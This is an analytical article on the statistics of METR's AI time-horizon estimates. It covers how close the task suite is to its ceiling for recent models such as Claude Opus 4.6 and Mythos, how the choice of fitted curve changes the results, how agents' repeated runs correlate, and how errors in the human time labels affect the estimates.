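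Models can also begin to saturate long tasks before the tasks are ready. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which a model must rewrite an existing program from scratch. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. According to LawrenceC, models had partly saturated MirrorCode while its makers were still working on it, and its tasks turned out to be less like those already in the suite. A horizon above the ceiling would also depend heavily on the type of long task METR chose. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software work in March, when the estimate from METR's suite was about 12 hours.

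Cotra also doubts that task length is still a meaningful measure far above the ceiling. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can usually split a month of work into parts and do them in parallel, and some of those parts may take only a few days. If most month-long projects can be divided this way, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, and a horizon of 500 hours would mean little. She expects that this won't quite work, because dividing up a project well also takes a long time.

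In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours and wondered whether METR's task writers could keep up. The formula gives a rough idea of how long their tasks would need to be. A model with a 100-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87 would have a 10% chance of success on tasks of about 1,250 hours. With Opus 4.6's slope, the figure would be about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work.

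### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour notice

In March 2026, METR had limited time to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

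"At least 16 hours" most likely means that the fitted horizon came out above 16 hours and METR declined to say how far above. The 16-hour figure is not a lower bound in the statistical sense, since it lies well inside the interval, which starts at 8.5 hours.

The critics had predicted in April that METR's results would show Mythos to be significantly better than Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6. Judging by the published intervals, the second half came true, since the interval for Mythos lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A steeper curve would explain why the stronger model, oddly, has the narrower interval, but the upper limit for Mythos, 55 hours, is still far beyond the longest task.

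A single cut-off for all models is a simplification, because success on long tasks also depends on the slope. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87 has a predicted success rate of 37% on 30-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 has the same predicted rate with a 12-hour horizon. By this measure, it was already as close to the ceiling in February as a more typical model would be at 16 hours, so the notice should have appeared one model earlier.

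METR also tested a different version from the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two on some of its cybersecurity tests, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a blog post by an outside analyst. The launch version may therefore have had a longer horizon, but METR had no suite that could measure it.

Nguyen and Fithian date the end of METR's original chart to this Mythos estimate. METR's page later listed Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 among recent models without a horizon estimate. METR does not give a reason for each model, but says its capacity is limited and that it publishes an estimate once a model is public and it has a figure it "can stand behind".

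Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index of ability, and Anthropic publishes its own version, which adds internal tests. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the outside analyst read the values off Anthropic's plot and related them to METR's horizons. The fit was very close, with an R² above 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, and it predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for the launch version of Mythos Preview. A close fit among models that METR could measure is weak evidence that the relation holds for models it couldn't. Any flaw in METR's highest horizons also carries over into the prediction, and the analyst acknowledged that 40 hours was well above anything TH1.1 could confirm.

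### Reporting a model at the ceiling

METR has handled models near the ceiling in several ways. For Opus 4.6, it published an estimate with an interval. This keeps all the information, but people remember the estimate. Lee thinks the 12-hour figure did a lot to create the impression that progress had sped up in early 2026. It was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, a model two months older, and METR couldn't say whether the jump was real or an artefact. METR's David Rein wrote on X, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

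A lower bound, like the one for Mythos Preview, discourages that kind of reading. It also fits the evidence better, since METR has plenty of short tasks that a weaker model would have failed. But nobody can rank two models that both have horizons of "at least 16 hours", or calculate a growth rate from them, so models above that mark make the trend line harder to estimate. If METR gives a lower bound, the bottom of the interval would be a better choice than the suite's cut-off, because it corresponds to a definite probability.

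Publishing no number avoids false precision, but readers can't tell whether METR lacked time, lacked access or got a result it didn't trust. Missing estimates also aren't random, and if the strongest models are the hardest to measure, a chart that omits them will make the frontier look lower than it is. METR warns on its page that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

METR can still describe a model's performance when it doesn't publish a time horizon. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model in the series, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound, but didn't get one. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong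 measures of success. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This assessment is more useful than a horizon of "at least 16 hours" to somebody worried about automated research, but it relies on METR's judgement in a way that a fitted curve does not.

By September, METR was relying mostly on evidence from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and trends from earlier models. METR's own tests were a small supplement that included an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. The 212 benchmarks cover far more ground than the suite's 228 tasks, but outsiders can't easily check the scores a company reports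 for its own model.

Published horizons returned in November because TH2 added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, nevertheless describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". For any suite, METR could report a model's horizon together with how many of the long tasks it solved, as Cotra did with her 14 out of 19. That count doesn't depend on the shape of a fitted curve, and it shows how many long tasks the model still fails.

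## Fitting other curves to the same results

On 3 March 2026, METR lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12 after finding a mistake in the code that fits the curve. The model's task results had not changed. In a March note for METR on modelling choices, Alexander Barry explains the mistake and fits eleven other curves to the same passes and failures. Most of them give recent models a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve does, and often a longer 80% horizon.

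### The penalty on steep curves

METR meant to choose the horizon h and the slope b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Its code instead maximised

C × log-likelihood − b²

with C set to 10. The b² term penalises steepness, so between two curves that fit about equally well, the shallower one wins. Statisticians call this regularization, and they use it to keep estimates from running to extremes when data are scarce. But a slope of zero means that success doesn't depend on task length at all, and METR had no reason to nudge its estimates in that direction. The larger C is, the less the penalty counts. METR's corrected code keeps the term, because that was simpler than restructuring the program, and sets C to 100,000, which makes the effect negligible.

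The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, but it lengthened some horizons and shortened others. It applied only to the slope, so the curve still had to predict about the right number of passes overall. A curve that flattens under this condition turns around a balance point m, the average log length of the tasks that are informative about the model. If the curve gives log odds L at the balance point, then

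ln h = m + L/b

For a strong model, most of the informative tasks are shorter than the horizon, so L is positive and a smaller b gives a longer horizon. Suppose Opus 4.6's balance point is 90 minutes, a rough guess from the spread of task lengths in TH1.1. The corrected curve gives the model a 78% chance of success at that length, so L is 1.25. With a slope of 0.60, the horizon is eight times the balance point, or 12 hours. With a slope of 0.55, it is 9.7 times the balance point, or 14.5 hours. An error of 0.05 in the slope is therefore enough to account for the whole correction.

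For a weak model, most of the informative tasks are longer than the horizon, L is negative, and the same flattening shortens the horizon. The penalty also lowered every model's 80% horizon, especially for earlier models, because the 80% point is usually at a shorter task length than the balance point.

### Failures on very easy tasks

Opus 4.6's curve is still shallow after the correction, mainly because of failures on short tasks. Maximum likelihood fitting penalizes each run by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave its result. A failure where the curve predicts a 50% chance of success has a penalty of 0.69, while a failure where it predicts 99.9% has a penalty of 6.9, ten times as much. Barry gives the example of a model that passes 90% of its runs on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. The average penalty for those runs is about as high as if the curve had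 predicted 50%. The best-fitting curve therefore has to predict lower success on short tasks, and with only two parameters it can do so only by becoming shallower everywhere.

Opus 4.6 fails about 2% of its runs on tasks that take people up to four minutes. A curve with a nine-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87 predicts only one failure in about 240 runs on one-minute tasks, and one in about 1,100 on ten-second tasks. The observed failure rate is several times higher than that curve predicts, so the fitted curve is shallower and crosses 50% later.

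Barry tested how much this matters by marking every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass and fitting the usual curve again. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Together these figures imply a slope of about 0.9 instead of 0.6. METR's headline figure, the 50% horizon, had therefore dropped by three hours even though the results were strictly better.

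The same edit made no substantial difference to any other model's 50% horizon. Barry thinks this is because Opus 4.6 is closest to the suite's ceiling. Weaker models fail many long tasks, and those failures constrain the right-hand side of their curves.

### Curves that leave room for slips

One way to deal with slips is to cap the success rate. Barry's "reliability ceiling" multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so even the easiest task keeps a one-in-200 chance of failure. He based the figure loosely on research showing that people fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. In a variant, he also let a task's success rate differ from the rate its length predicts, so that several failures on one odd task count for less than the same number of independent, unexpected failures.

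Other curves approach 100% more slowly than the logistic curve. The Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, has extremely thick tails. The Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), comes from the study of survival times and treats a failed task as a death. To compare them, give all three the same horizon and the same steepness at the point where they cross 50%, matching a logistic slope of 0.87:

| Human time of the task | Logistic | Weibull | Cauchy |
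|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 of the horizon | 99.8% | 99.1% | 93.4% |
| 1/100 of the horizon | 98.2% | 96.2% | 90.2% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 88% | 85% | 82% |
| equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 12% | 5% | 18% |

For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the top row corresponds to tasks of 43 seconds. A 2% failure rate on such short tasks is much higher than the logistic curve predicts but unsurprising under the Cauchy curve, so these failures don't flatten the Cauchy fit. The bottom row matters for extrapolation because the three curves agree on the horizon, but their predicted success rates differ by a factor of more than three on tasks ten times as long.

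Barry also kept the logistic and Cauchy curves but fitted them by minimising squared differences between predicted and observed success rates. This penalises a failure at a predicted 99.9% chance of success four times as heavily as one at 50%, instead of ten times.

Barry also tried methods that assume no formula. In January, Thomas Kwa had recommended a spline, a curve made of smooth pieces joined together, constrained so that success never rises with task length. Barry fitted such a spline, as well as a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two of each length and two other methods that follow the data closely. Without a formula, only tasks near the crossing point help to locate it. An outside analyst who rebuilt METR's intervals with a local regression found them somewhat wider, though the trend over time looked much the same.

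Barry's last alternative keeps the logistic curve but gives every model the same slope. He reasoned that if a penalty should pull slopes anywhere, it should pull them towards the average slope, not towards zero. Predictions kept improving as he strengthened this pull, so he used a single slope for all models.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Other models generally move less. Barry lists the horizons from several of the curves after a correction for noise in the human times, together with the size of each correction. Undoing the corrections gives roughly these values:

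| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's method) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

The ceiling and the Weibull curve lower the 50% horizon by less than an hour, while the shared slope lowers it by more than three and a half hours. The two horizons in the last row imply a shared slope of about 0.84.

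### The test on held-out families

Barry compared the curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. For each model and task family, he fitted the curve without that model's runs on that family, predicted the model's success rates on the family's tasks, and measured the error. He held out whole families so that the fit wouldn't include the model's results on similar tasks.

The shared slope had the lowest error, both by squared difference and by likelihood. The local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions, including METR's original curve, did similarly well. Barry takes the result to mean that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth.

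That holds for the models taken together, but it is weaker evidence about the newest ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fits a separate logistic curve to each model's public METR results on TH1.1. The slopes are about 0.9 for Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3, both from 2025, and about 0.8 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They are lower still for the strongest models in early 2026, at 0.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.6 for Opus 4.6. Newer models may lose less of their ability as tasks get longer, or the curves may be shallow because of a few slips on short tasks and too few failures on long ones. Using a shared slope assumes that the first explanation is false. The held-out test can't distinguish the two, because every held-out task takes 30 hours or less and their predictions differ most for longer tasks.

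### One curve shape for all models

Barry's spline didn't beat the shared slope, probably because he fitted a separate one for each model, and one model's results on 228 tasks are too few to pin down a bend. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one spline to 26 models at once, using the same 228 tasks:

log odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a is the model's ability, b is a slope shared by all models, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that f is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The spline can be flat in one range and steep in another, as long as it never falls.

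Nguyen and Fithian also built an item-response model on top of the spline, in which two tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus an offset for its family and an offset of its own. The family offset serves the same purpose as METR's square-root weights. To get a horizon, they average over the offsets that a new task from a new family might have.

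They divided the 79 families into five groups and held out each group in turn, fitting on the other four and scoring the predictions on the held-out group. Two of their scores measure errors in the predicted success rates, as Barry's did. The other two measure the horizons themselves. For an 80% horizon, the score adds a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each pass on a longer one. Extending the horizon past a group of tasks therefore lowers the total penalty only if the model passes more than 80% of its runs on them, which is what an 80% horizon is supposed to mean. They computed each of the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 scores in total.

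The shared-slope logistic curve beat METR's original on 11 of the 12, which repeats Barry's finding with a different split of the data. The shared spline and the item-response fit both beat the shared-slope curve on all 12. The gains are small, though, and for most individual models they could be due to chance. A pattern appears only when all the models are pooled.

Most of the improvement comes from models with horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. This is because tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for AI in the range from 2 to 30 minutes. A straight line can't follow this flat stretch, so it predicts too high a success rate at one end and too low a rate at the other. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is also a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

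For the strongest models, the spline, the item-response fit and the shared-slope curve nearly coincide, because those models' horizons lie in the range where the spline is close to straight. Allowing the curve to bend therefore doesn't restore the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. By Barry's figures, the shared slope gives an estimate closer to eight hours.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability number a directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the item-response fit's own horizons did. A model's ability depends on its results at every task length, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. If the spline is right, METR's chart is a good guide to the models' ability on this suite, but its axis is misleading between two and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task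 difficulty against human time beside any horizon estimate. METR's November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

Pooling 26 models adds results but no new tasks, so the flat stretch could still come from the particular tasks METR wrote at those lengths. If so, the curve for another suite would bend somewhere else or not at all.

### Runs that agree with one another

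The logistic fit treats runs of the same task as independent, but in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome. If a model had an even chance of success on each run of a task, six independent runs would all have the same outcome about 3% of the time. GPT-5's runs all had the same outcome on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

This doesn't by itself make the fitted curve wrong, because a horizon depends only on average success rates, but it does affect how the fit weighs the evidence. If Opus 4.6 always fails one odd ten-second task, maximum likelihood counts six separate failures, each with the heavy penalty for failing a very easy task, although METR has learned only one fact about one task.

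The variant of Barry's reliability ceiling that lets success rates vary between tasks makes only a small correction for this. It sets the correlation between runs of the same task at 0.1, which raises the expected share of unanimous sets from 3% to 9% for six runs with an average success rate of 50%. Matching GPT-5's share of two thirds would require a correlation of about 0.7, and six runs would then carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response fit estimates the correlation from the data, after allowing for task difficulty. Model and task pairs with many runs therefore count for less than they would if the runs were independent.

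When runs tend to agree, an agent can consistently pass longer tasks. If runs were independent and all tasks of a given length were equally hard, a 50% chance of passing the same task four times out of four would require an 84% chance on each run. With a slope of 0.87, the longest task meeting that standard would be almost seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that it is only about 2.4 times shorter.

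### Whether agents fail early or late in a task

Success falls with task length much as survival falls with age, and several people have tried to infer from the curve how agents fail. According to Zhao, Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time explained METR's data well, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Fergus Hamilton later fitted Weibull curves and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, where 1 means a constant risk and a lower number means a falling one. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

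Zhao proves that the curve can't show whether the risk of failure changes within a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hourly risk within each task is constant. The agent passes 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Treating these figures as the results of a single process gives a 27% risk of failure in the first hour, but only about 4% an hour between the eighth hour and the 16th. The risk seems to fall because at eight hours almost all the remaining successes come from easy tasks.

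The within-task shape k is below 1 if risk falls during a task, 1 if it is constant and above 1 if it rises. Zhao's general result is that a logistic curve with slope b can arise from any k of at least b, so the slope sets only a lower limit on k. Opus 4.6's slope of about 0.6 is therefore compatible with falling, constant and rising risk, and measuring the same curve more precisely would not narrow the choice. Only a slope above 1, which means an 80% horizon longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon, would rule out constant or falling risk.

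Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. To pass a task twice, an agent has to get through the same risk of failure twice. If the risk is constant, that is exactly as hard as passing once on a task twice as long. If the risk falls as the task goes on, the equivalent single task is more than twice as long, because the extra hours are less risky than the early ones. If the risk rises, it is less than twice as long. In Zhao's notation, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long, a factor that can be estimated from how often both runs in a pair pass.

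For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 1.45 times as long, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9. On METR's first two suites, no model's interval lay entirely above two, so the data give no sign of falling risk. On TH1.0, the intervals for all five leading models lay entirely below two, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times to guard against a fault affecting one batch. On TH1.1, the evidence is more mixed. Only five leading models had enough runs from different batches, and three of their intervals lay entirely below two. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models' intervals lay entirely below two.

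These estimates depend on strong assumptions, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that runs of one task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. A large enough hidden correlation between runs would make a constant risk look like a rising one, and Zhao's check for such correlation had little statistical power.

Interpreting the result as a description of what happens during a task also requires assuming that an eight-hour task stopped halfway resembles a four-hour task. METR has never tried a task at two lengths, so this can't be tested with its data. A value of k above 1 might mean that mistakes compound during a task, or only that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time across tasks. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths, with several runs at each.

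Neither the shape of Opus 4.6's curve nor the agreement between runs supports the idea that agents that get through the first day mostly stop failing, so neither justifies extending the curve far beyond 30 hours.

Results may not distinguish between two curves, even when the curves assume different things about how failure works. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with an exponential decay, the curve that a constant risk of failure per minute would produce, on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves gave closely matching model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

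### How much the curve matters compared with the tasks

Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, which is consistent with the results for the 50% horizon. Switching between reasonable curves changes Opus 4.6's estimate by a factor of 1.5, while the published interval, which allows for a different draw of tasks, spans a factor of 12.

The two sources of uncertainty are also connected, because curves disagree most where tasks are missing. If METR had dozens of tasks on both sides of a model's horizon, with many passes on the shorter ones and many failures on the longer ones, almost any sensible curve would cross 50% at about the same length. Opus 4.6 is most affected by the choice of curve because it has the fewest tasks above its horizon. Adding long tasks would therefore reduce both kinds of uncertainty, but fitting a better curve to the TH1.1 results can't make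 up for having too few failures on long tasks.

The choice of curve still matters for two reasons. Errors from the draw of tasks can go either way, but most of the changes Barry tried shorten the recent 50% horizons. The shared slope also did best on the held-out test and did well in Nguyen and Fithian's test, so anyone who needs a single figure for Opus 4.6 from TH1.1 has somewhat better grounds for using eight hours than 12. That difference is about half a doubling, or nearly four months of progress at one doubling every seven months. It is small compared with the interval but large compared with the gaps between rival models that people argue about.

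The choice of curve also matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. Barry's alternatives change the 80% horizon by a factor of two. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and gets 80% horizons about ten times shorter than METR's. The published figure is therefore a rough guide for anyone who needs an agent to be 80% reliable.

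The choice of which results to count can matter more than the choice of curve. Zhao fits METR's type of curve to METR's public data but leaves out tasks with fewer than two runs and runs flagged with fatal errors. These fits give GPT-5.2 a horizon of about 17 hours and Opus 4.6 about 11. In METR's own estimates, GPT-5.2's horizon is about half of Opus 4.6's.

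## Errors in the human times and in the scoring of runs

Every curve METR fits uses two records for each task, how long the task takes a person and whether each of the agent's runs passed. The bootstrap doesn't change either record. A task labeled 24 hours keeps that label in every redraw, and a run that METR scored as a failure stays a failure.

### How far off a human time can be

A task's time label comes from the successes among about four timed human attempts. For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR instead uses a substitute, which is either a researcher's estimate, sometimes made with an expert's help, or the time of somebody who was testing whether the task worked. People attempted some of these tasks, but, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, METR treats the times as invalid if too few people succeeded. Substitutes are most common among the long tasks that matter most for current models.

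In METR's March note, Alexander Barry measured how noisy both kinds of label are, timed attempts and expert estimates. He treated the time of each successful attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a random error, and estimated the size of the error from tasks that several people had finished. For the expert estimates, he used tasks that METR had first estimated and later timed. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

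On the logarithmic scale, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n attempts divides the first figure by √n. For a task whose true length is eight hours, that gives:

| Source of the label | Standard deviation of the error in ln t | Range that holds 80% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.9 to 22 hours |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 3.9 to 16 hours |
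| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 4.9 to 13 hours |
| An estimate | 1.05 | 2.1 to 31 hours |

Timing one person once gives a more accurate task length than asking an expert to estimate it. An eight-hour task with an estimated time could be labelled almost anywhere from two hours to the top of the suite's range. The error figure for estimates may also be too low for the longest tasks, because Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody had finished.

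### Why the noise has a direction

Random errors in the labels widen the interval only slightly. If each of n tasks near a model's horizon has a label error with standard deviation s, the errors contribute a standard error of s/√n in ln h, and the draw of tasks contributes roughly 2/(b√n). Combined in quadrature, they make the interval wider by a factor of √(1 + s²b²/4), whatever the number of tasks. With s at 1.05 and slopes between 0.6 and 0.87, that is 5 to 10%, not far from the 14% that ErnestScribbler found. METR's interval already includes some of this noise, because its redraws vary in which mislabeled tasks they include.

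The larger problem is bias. Tasks that really take people 24 hours are rare in the suite, and tasks of six to 12 hours are more common, so an expert's estimate of 24 hours is more likely to be too high than too low.

If true task lengths centre on one hour, with 80% between about nine minutes and seven hours, a task that an expert estimates at 24 hours typically has a true length of about eight and a half hours. If the 24 hours is instead the average of four timed attempts, the typical true length is about 20 hours. These figures depend on the assumed spread of lengths, but the longest labels come out too long under any spread in which long tasks are scarce.

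When a task labelled 24 hours takes only eight, a strong model that passes it gets credit for 24-hour work. A few tasks with short labels really take hours, and the model's failures on them count as failures on easy work. Success therefore falls more slowly with labelled length than with true length, so the fitted curve is too shallow.

METR's old penalty on steep curves had the same effect, so the balance-point formula, ln h = m + L/b, applies here too. Its counterpart for the 80% horizon is

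ln h₈₀ = m + (L − ln 4)/b

With the same rough figures for Opus 4.6 as before, raising the slope from 0.60 to 0.77 would shorten the 50% horizon from 12 to 7.6 hours. The 80% horizon would hardly change, because L (1.25) is close to ln 4 (1.39).

For a weaker model whose informative tasks lie evenly around its horizon, L is zero, so flattening the curve lowers the 80% horizon but doesn't move the 50% horizon. If noise lowers the slope from 0.87 to 0.75, the 80% horizon falls by about 22%.

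In METR's data, Barry found that noise in the labels made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 but consistently lowered 80% horizons. He attributes the lower 80% horizons to an asymmetry. If a ten-hour task is labeled as one hour, the model fails where the curve predicts it will almost always pass, and this failure shifts the fit a lot. If a six-minute task is labeled as one hour, the model passes, but it probably would have passed a real one-hour task too, so the fit changes little.

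This also explains why METR was relaxed about the issue in 2025. Thomas Kwa writes in METR's January note that adding random noise to the human times had minimal impact on the original paper's results. The best model in that paper had a horizon of about an hour, far shorter than the suite's longest tasks. The same noise has a larger effect on the estimate for a model whose horizon is near the length of those tasks.

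### Capping the longest tasks

Barry's simplest check was to cap every task's time label at eight hours and fit the curves again. He chose eight because he thinks several tasks in the suite really take that long, so the cap should remove exaggerated labels without understating task lengths for the suite as a whole.

The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, which for Opus 4.6 would mean a little over ten hours. Older models and 80% horizons moved less. Barry would expect some drop anyway, because shortening tasks mechanically shortens horizons. He is somewhat reassured that a few models stayed above eight hours, which suggests that wildly exaggerated labels on the longest tasks aren't producing the long horizons.

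However, with the cap in place, the longest label is eight hours, so a ten-hour horizon is longer than any task's label and depends on the shape of the curve. As Barry points out, the cap also doesn't correct a two-hour task labeled as six hours, and such errors flatten the curve too.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

His second check addresses errors in the time labels at every task length. It uses SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds more noise to the labels at several levels, measures how the results change, and extrapolates the trend back to zero noise. Removing the noise directly would require knowing the true times.

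Barry made 200 noisier copies of the data at each level λ. In each copy, he multiplied every label by a random error whose variance was λ times the variance already there: 0.78²/n for a task with n successful attempts and 1.05² for an estimate. He left the very short SWAA tasks alone. The total noise in a copy is then 1 + λ times the original amount. He fitted the curve to each copy and related the horizons to the noise level:

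horizon with extra noise / original horizon = exp(βλ)

Total noise would be zero at λ = −1, so the estimate without noise is the original horizon times exp(−β).

With METR's usual curve, the corrected 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published 12 hours. That reduction implies a β of about 0.45, so doubling the noise would lengthen the horizon by a little over half on average. The corrected 80% horizon is 1 hour 16 minutes, 9% longer than before the correction. The two corrected horizons imply a slope of 0.77.

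Barry ran the same correction with other curves:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon as fitted | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's method) | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

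The correction reduces the ratio of the highest figure to the lowest from 1.4 to 1.15, so much of the apparent disagreement between curves comes from how they respond to noise in the labels. The shared slope moves by only 6%, probably because it is estimated from all the models together, and most of them have horizons in the middle of the suite, where more of the labels are measured times. These results strengthen the case for using about eight hours, rather than 12, as a single figure for Opus 4.6. They aren't independent confirmation, though, because every row uses the same passes and labels.

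The private-task figures, which leave out RE-Bench, show how the adjustments pile up, but they aren't a better estimate.

The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as he believes the data already contain, the middle 95% of the noisy copies ranged from no change in Opus 4.6's horizon to a 150% increase. Inverting that range gives anything from no correction to a 60% reduction. The method failed for the local regression because some of the noisy fits never crossed 50%.

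SIMEX also assumes that a label is the true length with random error added. This fits timed attempts, but it may not fit experts' estimates. Suppose an expert can't tell whether a task would take five hours or 40 and cautiously says 14. If experts usually hedge like this, the true lengths of tasks labeled 14 hours scatter evenly around 14, so there is no surplus of overestimates to correct. Most of the longest tasks have estimated labels, so a good part of the 36% depends on how experts guess. Barry says he is unsure about both the form and the size of the noise, and calls neither of his checks conclusive.

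### People who did not finish

Barry also notes that some people failed the tasks, a problem he didn't try to solve. Kwa explains that METR ignores these attempts because people often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task.

Leaving out the people who gave up makes tasks look shorter. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in four, and the other two give up after six and eight hours. METR's method uses only the successful times and gives their geometric mean, 2.8 hours. But the task would have taken the other two people more than six and more than eight hours.

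Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include this kind of partial information. If human times vary as much as Barry found, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in ln t, the most likely typical time for this task is 5.9 hours, twice METR's figure.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis accounted for failed attempts across the suite and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. For Opus 4.6, that would raise the horizon from 12 hours to between 15 and 18.

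Correcting for failed attempts moves the estimate in the opposite direction from Barry's correction because the two address different errors. Barry's addresses random errors in both directions, which bias the estimate because the longest labels contain more overestimates than underestimates. Failed attempts cause an error in one direction, since a task's label is too short whenever the slowest people drop out of the average. If the two effects simply multiplied, Opus 4.6's horizon would be between 9.8 and 11.3 hours, not far below the published figure. Nobody has run both corrections together, and they may interact, since people presumably fail long tasks more often than short ones.

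How much weight the failures deserve depends on why people gave up. Survival analysis is reliable only if when someone quits is unrelated to how long they would have needed to finish. Someone who quits because the work is hopeless would probably have needed far longer than the calculation assumes. Quitting because of a software fault, or because the bonus isn't worth another day, is much weaker evidence about the task. METR has played down its figures for how often people succeed, on the grounds that participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

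*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using these figures anyway, since imperfect human data may still be a better standard than a fixed 50%. Its measure is the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. If people finished only 40% of 16-hour tasks and a model passed 45% of them, the model would be ahead at that length, although its 50% horizon would be shorter than 16 hours. The problem with incentives is more serious for this measure than for METR's, because every person who gave up out of boredom lowers the success rate the model has to beat.

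### Errors that every task shares

The logistic formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and does not change the slope. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is an error of this kind. Its natural logarithm is 0.83, close to Barry's 0.78, so the two analyses give similar estimates of how much people vary.

METR timed many people, so an error that large would be surprising if it came from chance alone, but it could easily come from the choice of people. METR's contractors lacked the context that professionals have in their own jobs, and according to Kwa they were also slower than top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be. An AI company estimating how much of its own staff's work a model could do should therefore assume shorter horizons than METR publishes. More data from the same contractors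 wouldn't settle which horizon to use, because that depends on whose times are counted.

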